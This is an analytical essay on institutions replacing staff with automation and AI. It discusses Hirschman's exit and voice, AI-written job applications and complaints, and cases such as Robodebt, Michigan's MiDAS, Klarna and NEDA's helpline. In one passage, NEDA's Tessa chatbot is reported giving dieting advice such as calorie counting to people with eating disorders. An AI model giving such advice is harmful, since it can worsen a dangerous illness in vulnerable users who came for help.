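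Poor access to care only partly explains why people turn to AI for health advice. In a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF, about one in five of those who did so said they could not get an appointment or had no regular doctor, and a similar share said they had trouble affording care. More of them wanted quick answers, information before a visit, or privacy. Shpiner also connects chatbot use with falling trust in medicine. Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust* cites a survey in which the share of Americans with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024. ChatGPT appeared more than halfway through that period, so it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the decline.

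If Shpiner is right, many questions to chatbots are complaints that never reach the clinic. The clinic has less reason to hire another doctor when patients ask a chatbot instead of ringing every morning for an appointment. Shpiner would like clinics to offer their own chatbot and have staff review patients' questions within a day or so, as emergency departments do with patients they have sent home. Clinics would then hear from some of the patients who now turn elsewhere. But the reviews would take staff time, and the service might not attract the 18 percent of adults in Pew's survey who ask chatbots about things they are uncomfortable discussing.

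Chatbots can strengthen complaints too. Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, describes a writer in rural Virginia who asked ChatGPT how to persuade her doctor to take her off a heart drug. It gave her a five-part plan and a script, and the doctor reluctantly agreed. This changed one prescription but did not improve the clinic for anyone else, whereas Hirschman's argument depends on complaints that also improve the service for people who never complained.

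Researchers have often failed to separate these kinds of complaint. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Dowding and colleagues (2000) reviewed three decades of work on Hirschman's ideas and called the results "somewhat disappointing". They concluded that testable predictions would require distinguishing several kinds of exit and voice. Individual cases show that complaints can matter. After her mother died in Stafford Hospital in England in 2007, Julie Bailey started a campaign with other families that helped bring about a public inquiry into neglect there. But the hospital's managers and regulators had ignored many earlier complaints, so the second and third premises do not always hold.

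### The food bank argument

A substitute can also reduce pressure for reform among people who never needed the service. In *Sweet Charity? Emergency Food and the End of Entitlement* (1998), the sociologist Janet Poppendieck argued that American food charity had become a "moral safety valve". Donors felt they had done something about hunger, and politicians could cut public food aid because they were confident nobody would starve. Running soup kitchens also took up the time of the people most likely to campaign against poverty. Similarly, a council could defend closing an advice bureau by pointing out that residents can use a chatbot for free.

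Poppendieck objected to using food banks to replace adequate public support, but not to using them to supplement it. Christina Martin, who ran a national network of food-rescue programmes, replied in *Hunger Must Be Fought on All Fronts* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 1998) that such groups also campaigned for public support and taught businesses how much hunger there was. In an interview with Mann (2008), Poppendieck said that some food banks had told her they had become more active in politics since reading her book, but that the most consistent change she had seen was that need kept growing.

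Later events do not fit a simple version of her claim, because private charity did not prevent a large expansion of public aid. Federal spending on food stamps rose from about $17 billion in 2000 to about $80 billion in 2013, while food banks were also growing. A deep recession caused much of that rise, and nobody can say how much Congress would have spent without food banks.

Martin's reply is less convincing when applied to chatbots. Food bank volunteers meet hungry people every week, and some of these volunteers become campaigners. When a chatbot gives a tenant bad advice about an eviction, no volunteer sees what happens next.

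### When departures improve a service

Hirschman made the same argument about state schools. Parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the state school loses the parents who would have pressed it to improve. Since 1981, Chile has given private schools public money for each pupil they enrol. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola found in 2006 that the policy had not raised average test scores, but that many of the better-off pupils had left the state schools.

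Competition had better results in Florida. David Figlio and Cassandra Hart (2014) studied a programme that helped poor pupils pay for private school. After the state announced it, test scores rose more in public schools with more private schools nearby, even before any pupils had left. The gains were small, though larger in schools that risked losing federal money if poor pupils left.

Hospitals in England also improved. From 2006 patients could choose their hospital, and hospitals received a fixed price for each patient they treated. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper (2013) found that death rates fell more in areas where hospitals had more competitors, without an increase in spending.

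The way each service was paid probably explains much of the difference between the hospitals and the Nigerian railway. The railway's managers could rely on the treasury, whereas the hospitals lost money whenever a patient went elsewhere. An advice bureau with a fixed grant is more like the railway. A funder could instead pay the bureau for each case, but the bureau might then prefer easy cases, and it could still struggle to win clients back from a free chatbot that answers at night.

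An overloaded bureau may serve its remaining clients better when some leave. If the ten confident writers go and the advisers still resolve 60 cases a week, the other 90 clients have 60 cases resolved instead of 54. The rebuilt bureau would have resolved about 76 of their cases. Suppose only pressure from the ten could have brought about the rebuild. Their departure then harms the others only if that pressure had more than about a 27 percent chance of success.

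Departures can also provoke complaints instead of replacing them. In East Germany in 1989, seeing thousands of people leave the country led many who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. People who leave a clinic for a chatbot are much harder to see, so their leaving is less likely to prompt others to complain.

The surveys and commentaries above do not measure whether chatbots have reduced pressure for reform, so that loss of pressure is a plausible risk rather than an established effect. The evidence from Florida and England gives a reason to expect pressure to increase in services that lose money when users leave. Researchers could test for either effect by tracking complaints, press coverage and funding in places where chatbot use grew at different speeds.

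### Why a free letter carries less information

AI also makes complaining and applying almost effortless, an effect that Hirschman's railway could not illustrate. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why the effort a message takes can matter as much as its content. Suppose a good programmer needs 10 minutes to tailor an application letter to a particular job, and a poor one needs 40. If the better chance of getting the job is worth 20 minutes to each of them, only the good programmer will tailor the letter. An employer can then tell them apart even if the letter contains no evidence of skill. Once AI cuts both times to nearly nothing, both send tailored letters, and the employer can no longer use the letters to tell them apart.

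In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application matched the job description, and click records to see how long applicants spent on each application.

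Before ChatGPT's release, applicants who took longer wrote more closely tailored applications, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, tailoring an application better by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering her price by $26. By 2024, the same improvement was equivalent to a price cut of only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the applicant would do the job well. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

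Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by simulating the earlier market without any information from written applications. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so employers who had little besides price to judge by hired them less often. The site's ratings and work histories could not make up for the lost information, because what employers could see about an applicant explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

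The simulated loss to the market as a whole was only 1 percent, since employers paid 5 percent less in wages and came out slightly ahead. The simulation probably overstates the effect on which applicants were hired as of 2024, because employers still placed some value on tailored letters then. It also does not allow employers to replace the letters with something else, such as a short test.

Help with writing can also make applications more informative. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on another online labour market. Those who received automatic help with the language of their résumés were hired 8 percent more often, and their employers were no less satisfied with them. The tool mainly corrected errors, which may have kept employers from seeing people's skills. A tool that writes tailored letters for jobseekers is different,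 because employers learned about applicants from the effort they put into tailoring.

### Floods of papers and complaints

In October 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each person to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. The total still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. The limit affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers a month, and it doesn't restrict how many people submit.

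For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five papers and required a video in which an author explains the work. By November 2026 the public list of submissions had 1,665 entries, compared with about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Such a paper may be entirely correct, and a reader who only wants the theorem loses nothing. But readers who used to take a good paper as evidence that its author understood the subject lose that evidence.

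People also use AI to complain. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Use was slightly higher in areas where people had less education. This is encouraging because it suggests AI can help people who used to find formal complaints hard to write. The estimate does not show how many of these people would have complained anyway.

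The best-known figures on AI in the courts come from the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a list of cases in which someone submitted material invented by AI, usually references to court decisions that do not exist. The list passed 500 cases in late 2025, and many of them involved people without a lawyer. It leaves out filings in which AI made no mistakes or nobody noticed the mistakes it made, so it cannot show how much AI has added to the courts' work.

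Whether a flood of complaints does harm depends on how many the recipient can read. Suppose that 10 of the 40 clients whom the bureau fails each week have a serious grievance. Writing to the funder takes an evening, so only clients with serious grievances bother, and only four of them write well enough to try. The funder gets four letters, all serious. With AI, all 40 clients write. If an official has time to read eight letters, chosen at random, she finds two serious ones on average, half as many as before. If she can read more than 16, she finds more than four on average, including some from people who could not have written one without AI.

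### Can institutions answer with AI?

An institution can use AI to read what AI has written, but this works only if the information it needs is still in the text. Galdin and Silbert found that their model's scores differed from human readers' scores no more than the readers' scores differed from each other. So an employer could easily find the most closely tailored of 63 applications, but that would not help much, because tailoring no longer shows who made an effort. The employer would learn more from a short paid trial.

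Complaints are easier for software to sort because they usually contain checkable facts. If half the letters it selected were serious, the official who reads eight would again see four serious ones. Software could also show that 15 of the 40 letters describe the same mistake by the housing office, which the original four letters might never have revealed. But people would soon learn to make minor grievances sound serious, so the software would need to check their claims against the bureau's case files. If the funder instead let AI answer the letters, clients might get quicker and politer replies, but their complaints would put no pressure on anyone with the power to change the service.

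Another response is to make complaining take more effort again, as STOC did with its videos. This deters people whose grievance is not worth an evening's work. A fee is simpler, but it tends to keep out people who do not have the money, however serious their grievance is. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking an employer to a tribunal, partly to discourage weak claims. The number of claims fell by about two thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented people from getting justice.

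## Cases in which automation replaced a staffed service

An advice bureau considering a chatbot can look at services that have already replaced their staff with a machine. It would want to know what the staff did, including unrecorded work, what the machine improved, what went wrong, who was harmed, and whether the staff could have come back. Five cases have good enough records to answer most of these questions. Two are government systems that wrongly accused people of owing money, and the others are a charity's helpline, the telephone exchange and the bank branch. Only the helpline's replacement was a chatbot. The other four machines followed fixed rules, so they are better evidence of what automation does to an institution than of what modern AI can do.

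### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid them, compared the income people had declared with what their employers had told the tax office, and the two often differed. Before 2015, officers reviewed about 20,000 of these files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview of a royal commission's findings, describes how an officer looked through the file for an explanation, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department claimed debts only after this review.

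In 2015 the Australian government approved an automated replacement, which became known as Robodebt. The department sent people a letter telling them to explain online the difference between the income they had reported and their employer's figure. If someone did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread their income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

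In an invented example, a woman is on benefits with no income for 13 fortnights, then works for the other 13 and earns A$1,000 a fortnight. Benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. She owes nothing, because she earned nothing while on benefits. But the software averages her income over the year to A$500 a fortnight and calculates that the department overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. A 10 percent penalty, which the real scheme charged, brings her debt to A$2,860.

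Robodebt increased the number of cases the department could handle. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases officers had reviewed in a year. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. That estimate seems to have been based on the assumption that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies would reveal a similar number of debts. As the commission's overview points out, a discrepancy is not always an overpayment, and the officers had probably already found most of the money by starting with the worst files.

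The officers had also checked whether a debt existed at all, work that the savings estimate left out. Robodebt passed this work to the people receiving the letters. They had to produce payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In its pilots, only about 40 percent of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

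Staff noticed the harm early. The Canberra Times reports that front-line workers tried to raise the alarm and later told the commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. In *‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts*, Bannister describes the evidence of a former social worker at the department, who said senior employees responded to such concerns with "so sad, too bad". The public also complained loudly, and by January 2017 newspapers were full of stories about false debts, including one about a young man's suicide. Ministers responded by attacking the critics.

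The scheme continued despite the complaints and several legal warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because averaging alone proved nothing, but the department corrected only those cases and kept pursuing the rest. It gave up debts based only on averaging in November 2019, when it was about to settle a Federal Court case and almost three years after the faults became public.

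The people who received the letters bore the harm first, and taxpayers later paid for much of it. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel another A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action added about A$112 million in 2022, but according to SBS, that settlement did not take account of evidence the royal commission later uncovered. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Shared equally among the roughly 125,000 people who had registered, that would be A$3,800 each. Instead of saving A$1.7 billion, the scheme had a net cost of A$565 million before the new settlement, according to a commission estimate quoted in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

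While Robodebt was still running, its online system worked so badly that the department brought in large numbers of temporary and agency workers to answer enquiries. These workers helped the public cope with the scheme instead of checking debts before the department claimed them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended more face-to-face help, more social workers and proper consultation with front-line staff when designing new programmes. In its response, the Australian Government promised to put humans "back at the centre" of such services. Donnelly, the head of the public service union, objected that the latest budget had cut the agency's staff again. In November 2023 the government announced that it would hire 3,000 more staff.

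### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS, which was designed to find fraud without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. Claimants who later sued described how it worked, and a federal appeals court summarised their account in 2019. When a claimant's records did not match her employer's, the system sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she did not answer within ten days, it recorded her as having committed fraud. It could also spread her earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did over a year. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

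Michigan Public (2016) reported in December that a state review had found 93 percent of the fraud findings it examined to be wrong. That rate applied to findings made by the computer (Associated Press, 2017). Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a lower reversal rate, 47.5 percent, for the next cases, those reviewed so far that year.

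By August 2017 Michigan's agency had reversed 85 percent of about 40,000 fully automated findings, and 44 percent of about 22,600 in which an employee had taken some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so employee involvement may not account for all of the difference. Employees had also helped to accuse nearly 10,000 people wrongly. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who sums up the Australian report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Michigan's figures suggest that having a human in the loop helps but is far from enough when the human is given bad evidence.

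Because fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate system can accuse mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 95 of them along with 5 percent of the honest claims, or 495. Then 84 percent of the people it flags are innocent. If an employee checked all 590 flagged claims and cleared nine in ten of the honest ones, about 50 innocent people would remain accused. The employee would read only 6 percent of all claims, so dropping this check would save the agency little work and leave about 445 more innocent people accused.

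Claimants waited years to recover any of the money MiDAS cost them. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, according to Bridge Michigan. Nobody seems to have reviewed the fraud decisions staff made before 2013 in the same way, so it is unclear whether MiDAS was less accurate than they were, but its 85 percent error rate makes it hard to believe that it was an improvement.

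The agency later had trouble hiring staff and replacing the system. Michigan Public's *State audit finds unemployment agency practices made it vulnerable to fraud* (2022) describes an audit which found that the agency took on more than 5,500 new employees without proper background checks when unemployment soared during the COVID-19 pandemic. MiDAS did not cause the surge in claims, which would have strained any agency, but it did make changes harder. In its reply to another audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that the ageing system and dependence on the supplier had limited its ability to respond. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency awarded a $78 million contract for a replacement that would take two years to put into operation. Contracts and data formats can create this kind of lock-in even when the tool is bad.

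By then MiDAS was also making mistakes in the claimants' favour. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a later audit found that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4 percent of the time because it had programmed the software incorrectly.

### The eating disorder helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* says nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year. Six paid employees supervised about 200 volunteers, so each volunteer answered an average of about 350 people a year.

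Both sides in the dispute that followed agreed that NEDA's helpline was overloaded. In Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023), a helpline worker wrote that contacts had risen by 107 percent since the start of the pandemic and that those involving suicide, self-harm or child protection had nearly tripled. The staff formed a union, which said it wanted to be able to provide a better service. Four days after they won recognition, NEDA told them they would lose their jobs, according to a union member cited by Gizmodo. In an email on 31 March 2023, quoted by WYSU (2023), the charity's chief executive told the volunteers that it would turn to "a moderated, fully automated resource" called Tessa.

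Former staff accused NEDA of breaking the union. NEDA denied it and told reporters that rising demand, longer waits and a largely volunteer staff were creating more legal liability, according to Fortune (2023). The timing supports the staff's accusation, but the problems NEDA cited were real, and the public record does not show whether they or the union mattered more. Either way, the reachable alternative was probably a helpline with more paid staff and better training, which NEDA would have had to find the money for.

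Tessa was a poor substitute for the helpline because it did a different job. It led people through exercises meant to prevent eating disorders, using a limited set of prepared replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led its development, told reporters that it was not an open-ended tool or a "listening ear" like the helpline. In a randomised trial published in 2022, about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder either used Tessa or went on a waiting list, and those who used it became slightly less concerned about their weight and shape. The trial is evidence that Tessa was better than nothing at prevention, but it is little evidence of how Tessa would serve someone who already has an eating disorder and contacts a helpline in a crisis.

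The helpline's volunteers offered more than information. In KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, the helpline worker Abbie Harper says there is "something very special" about sharing lived experience with another person. NEDA offered its volunteers other roles, including testing the chatbot, but none involved supporting people one to one.

The public learned of the plan on 24 May 2023. Within days, users reported that Tessa had given them dieting advice, such as counting calories, which can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took the chatbot offline on 30 May but still closed the helpline on 1 June. The company that ran Tessa had added a generative AI feature the year before, so this version differed somewhat from the one researchers had tested.

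NEDA could have tried to rehire its staff that week, since they had only just left and still knew the work, but the dispute was an obstacle. Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do* (2023) reprints a statement of 2 June in which the union urged supporters to give their time and money to other organisations. NEDA did not bring the helpline back, and two years later it was using its website to direct people to helplines run by other charities. Those charities reduced the harm, but they had to take on the extra demand without NEDA's volunteers.

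### Telephone operators

For the first decades of the telephone in the United States, a caller told an operator whom she wanted to reach, and the operator connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that operators at AT&T, which ran most of the network, also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers, helped callers with faulty lines and handled emergencies. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

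AT&T was slow to automate partly because its operators were good. In tests in the early 1900s, automatic equipment offered neither real savings nor better service. After about another decade of development, the machines could match operators on connection times and errors, and in 1917 AT&T began recommending them for large cities. Those cities had the most to gain because the operators' work grew much faster than the number of customers. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000.

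The other reason was that almost everything else in the business depended on the operators. Feigenbaum and Gross model this with a cost for each activity, such as billing. The cost is

g = 1 − ½α(γ<sub>0</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub>) − β·m.

Here γ<sub>0</sub> is 1 if the company has automated call switching and 0 if not, and γ<sub>i</sub> is defined the same way for the activity itself. The parameter α measures the saving from automation, and β is the benefit of using the same technology for both. The variable m is 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not. With invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and leaving aside the price of the equipment, an entirely manual exchange costs 0.80 per activity. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.85, while automating everything lowers it to 0.50.

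The manual exchange was therefore a local optimum, and automation was a better arrangement that AT&T could not reach through small changes. Here the institution was stuck with the staffed service, whereas the usual worry is that it will get stuck with a new tool that works. AT&T moved to automation by changing many things together. It gave customers new telephones and directories, taught them to dial, and put letters on the dial so that they could still use the old exchange names. Preparing a single exchange usually took two or three years, and the changeover itself took a few minutes.

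AT&T also kept people for much of the work that the machines could not do. The number of operators in a city fell by nearly half after the change, and those who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. They tended to be older and more experienced. The advice bureau would do something similar if it gave routine letters to the chatbot and difficult cases to senior advisers.

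The operators who lost their jobs suffered most of the harm. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed about 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace women who changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with operators elsewhere and with similar women in other jobs. The switch made operators who were over 25 at the first census about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later. Operators still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

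Younger women who had not yet started work did better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a city changed over, but the share of young women with jobs did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries or waitresses. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. These jobs were little help to an operator who was already 30 when her exchange closed. Some callers also resented having to dial, and newspapers of the time reported higher charges to cover the cost of the equipment.

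The automatic network could fail on a larger scale than one run by operators. On 15 January 1990 a software fault spread through AT&T's 114 long-distance switches, which all ran the same program, and about half of all calls failed for nine hours. Such failures were rare. In a 1997 study of two years of American telephone outages, Richard Kuhn found that software errors caused 14 percent of the outages but only about 2 percent of customers' lost service time. He thought human intervention was one reason the network was reliable. By then technicians did this work, and AT&T could not have returned to operators because it had long since removed their switchboards.

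### Cash machines

Banks began installing cash machines around 1970, and many people expected tellers to disappear. The economist James Bessen found that the average American urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. David Autor, another economist, wrote in 2015 that the number of tellers in the United States had risen from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

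The extra branches do not quite explain that rise. An area with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each would employ 2,000 tellers. With 143 branches and 13 tellers in each, it would employ 1,859, about 7 percent fewer. Other growth in banking must have made up the difference, and looser rules on where banks could open branches also contributed. Tellers became a smaller share of all workers over those 30 years. Cash machines did not eliminate the job, but the popular claim that they created more work for tellers is overstated.

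Cash machines let customers withdraw money at night and at weekends. They took over a task that was easy to separate from the rest of a teller's work, and tellers spent more of their time answering questions, solving problems and selling loans and credit cards. Feigenbaum and Gross mention this as another case in which automating one task changed how the whole branch worked. It is closer to the good outcome for the advice bureau, in which advisers spend the time they save on hard cases, though a bank has a more obvious reason to do this because loans make money.

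Branches and teller jobs later declined as customers moved to online and mobile banking. The number of American tellers fell to about 350,000 by 2023. The consumer group Which? reports that British banks closed more than 6,000 branches between 2015 and 2025. People who are old, disabled or without a good internet connection lose the most when a branch closes. Blaming the cash machine for this would be unfair, since it kept branches profitable for decades, but the case looks better if the years after 2010 are left out.

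A staffed branch is also a weaker fallback than it seems. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed. Many customers could not use online banking, and the failure also affected every branch because tellers relied on the same system. Like a hospital, a bank needs copies of its records that staff can read when the system is down before they can serve as a fallback.

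### How the five cases compare

| Case | Work that the machine left undone | What improved | Who bore the harm | Could the staff return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Finding out whether a debt existed | Number of letters sent | Benefit recipients, then taxpayers | Partly, at first as temporary workers |
| MiDAS | Checking evidence before an accusation | Number of cases processed | Unemployed people, then taxpayers | Only through hurried hiring |
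| Helpline | Listening, and help in a crisis | Perhaps prevention | People seeking help, and the staff | Possible in June 2023, but NEDA did not try |
| Telephone exchange | Enquiries, emergencies and billing, which AT&T moved to other staff or machines | Capacity in large cities | Older operators | No, and callers did not need them |
| Cash machine | Advice and sales, which tellers kept | Access to cash at any hour | Few people at first | Most had never left |

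The local-optima argument concerns tools that beat the existing service on average, which Robodebt and MiDAS did not do. Robodebt broke the law and most of MiDAS's findings were wrong, so a theory of local optima adds little to the explanation that they were bad tools. They are more useful as evidence of how hard it is to stop using an automated system. The Australian government had counted on Robodebt's savings in its budget, which gave ministers a reason to defend it, and people on benefits could not switch to another benefits office.

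The NEDA helpline fits the argument more closely. NEDA lost the helpline's staff and volunteers, its relations with them broke down, and the service never returned. But nobody had shown that the chatbot, Tessa, was better than the helpline at anything the helpline did. The case would have tested the argument properly if the chatbot had answered most callers well and failed only the few in danger.

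The telephone exchange meets three of the argument's four premises. The machines served callers better, the change reached the whole business, and nobody could reverse it. It fails the other premise because callers gained far more than they lost. Cash machines also worked, and for a long time banks could have gone back to tellers, whom they still employed. So none of the five cases meets all four premises. This is evidence against the pattern being common, but these cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot show how rare it is.

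AT&T and the banks, unlike the institutions in the failed cases, made sure that somebody still did the work their machines did not do. AT&T also compared the machine with its operators before relying on it, whereas the Australian government started Robodebt's online system before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot. The bureau could copy the better cases at little expense by having its manager sit with the advisers for a week and write down everything they do that does not count as a resolved case. But AT&T also had money, decades of time and its own engineering department, and a charity with an overloaded helpline has none of these.

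### Why failures are easier to find

Investigators study failures far more closely than successes. The Robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 10,000 exhibits, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published a further report on the people the Robodebt commission had referred. Nobody holds an inquiry into a benefits office whose software pays the right amount on time. If 100 services automate, 10 fail, and researchers write about 8 of the failures and 4 of the successes, then two thirds of the published cases will be failures, compared with a tenth of all the services. Estimates of the risk based on well-known cases will therefore tend to be too high.

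The bias can also run the other way, because some failures are too gradual for anyone to investigate. Robodebt sent letters that people could show to a journalist or a court, but a service that slowly gets worse at difficult cases leaves no such evidence, and its clients may not know that they would once have got better help. Feigenbaum and Gross could measure what happened to the operators only because the census recorded their occupations and, decades later, their descendants put them in family trees. Nobody kept similar records of the people who looked for NEDA's helpline after it closed.

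## How institutions have gone back, and what keeps return possible

Some institutions have brought back a method or a workforce they had given up, unlike the charity that closed its helpline for good. Most restored only part of what they had dropped, and doing so was easier where someone had kept the old work going.

### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

A navigator with a sextant, a clock and a set of tables can work out a ship's position from the stars without an outside signal. GPS is faster and more accurate, so the US Navy let the older skill lapse. The Naval Academy cut its full course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s, according to Military Times (2015), and dropped the subject altogether in 2006.

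The US Navy began training ship navigators in celestial navigation again in 2011, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*. The Naval Academy resumed lessons in 2015 at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations. News reports gave cyberattacks as the reason, though Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, points out that electrical faults and satellite failures could also leave a ship without GPS. The Naval Academy got some of its curriculum from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships and still taught the subject, according to TheBlaze (2015).

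The Navy's return to celestial navigation took few resources because it was small. Arneson describes three hours of teaching within an existing navigation course, and some practice for the nearly 600 students who go on summer training cruises. Ocean Navigator objects that the syllabus leaves out the core of a celestial navigator's work. Three hours might help the Navy rebuild the skill over some months, but they would be little use to an officer whose GPS has just failed. The Coast Guard Academy also dropped celestial navigation, from 2005 to 2008, and later put it back into a general course, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

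The American armed forces are still finding out what they lose by relying on GPS. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a yearlong study that will use virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids.

### Cash in Sweden

Swedes use cash for about one in ten shop purchases, down from one in four in 2010, according to the Swedish government's *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026). Card and phone payments are quicker, but they stop when the network or a bank's computers fail. Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies have had to accept cash at staffed tills. The government wanted people to have a way to pay during crises and cyberattacks, and to help those who cannot pay digitally.

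The law does more to keep shops accepting cash than to bring cash back. In a 2024 survey that the government cites, 97 percent of grocers already took cash. The Swedish Social Democrats, who supported the law, called the duty to accept cash mainly normative. No authority enforces the duty, and a shop is exempt if cash would put its staff in danger or if handling it would force the shop to close. The supermarket chain Coop is keeping one of its 800 shops cash-free after repeated robberies, according to Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026). The Council on Legislation, which examines bills before parliament votes, had advised against the duty.

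Since 2021 Sweden's six largest banks have had to ensure that no more than 0.3 percent of the population lives over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. This rule was tested after Bankomat, the banks' joint cash machine company, took over its own cash transport from a contractor in mid-2025. Over the next few months, up to 30 percent of its machines were out of service at times, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank.

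The banks still met the 25-kilometre target, largely because the official count includes ICA supermarkets. By December these made up about 41 percent of all withdrawal points, but only customers of two banks can use them, and only when a shop has enough cash in the till. The rule also does not account for capacity, so banks could remove 838 machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still comply. A fallback can therefore meet the legal requirement but be too small for the emergency it is meant for.

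The government expects no extra costs for shops and limited costs for banks. But a preparedness officer at the grocers' trade body told Dagens PS that a few companies may end up paying for the whole country's cash system. The Riksbank also advises households to keep about 1,000 kronor in cash per adult at home, as its deputy governor noted in *Aino Bunge* (2026). This fallback is cheap, but the cash covers only a few days' shopping.

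### Two companies that wanted people back

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its new chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reports that repeat inquiries had fallen 25 percent and that the average conversation took two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the chatbot to improve its profit by $40 million that year. In 2025, however, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

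Klarna began a pilot in which people answer customers from home at hours they choose. One aim was to replace the few thousand agents who still worked for outside contractors, so the pilot may not have increased the total number of people answering customers. Klarna had never stopped using human agents, because it still had those contractors, and this made the return easy.

Klarna kept its chatbot for easy questions and improved its human service for the rest. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists it among companies whose AI fell short, but by early 2026 Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna also reported 49 percent fewer employees in the last quarter of 2025 than three years earlier.

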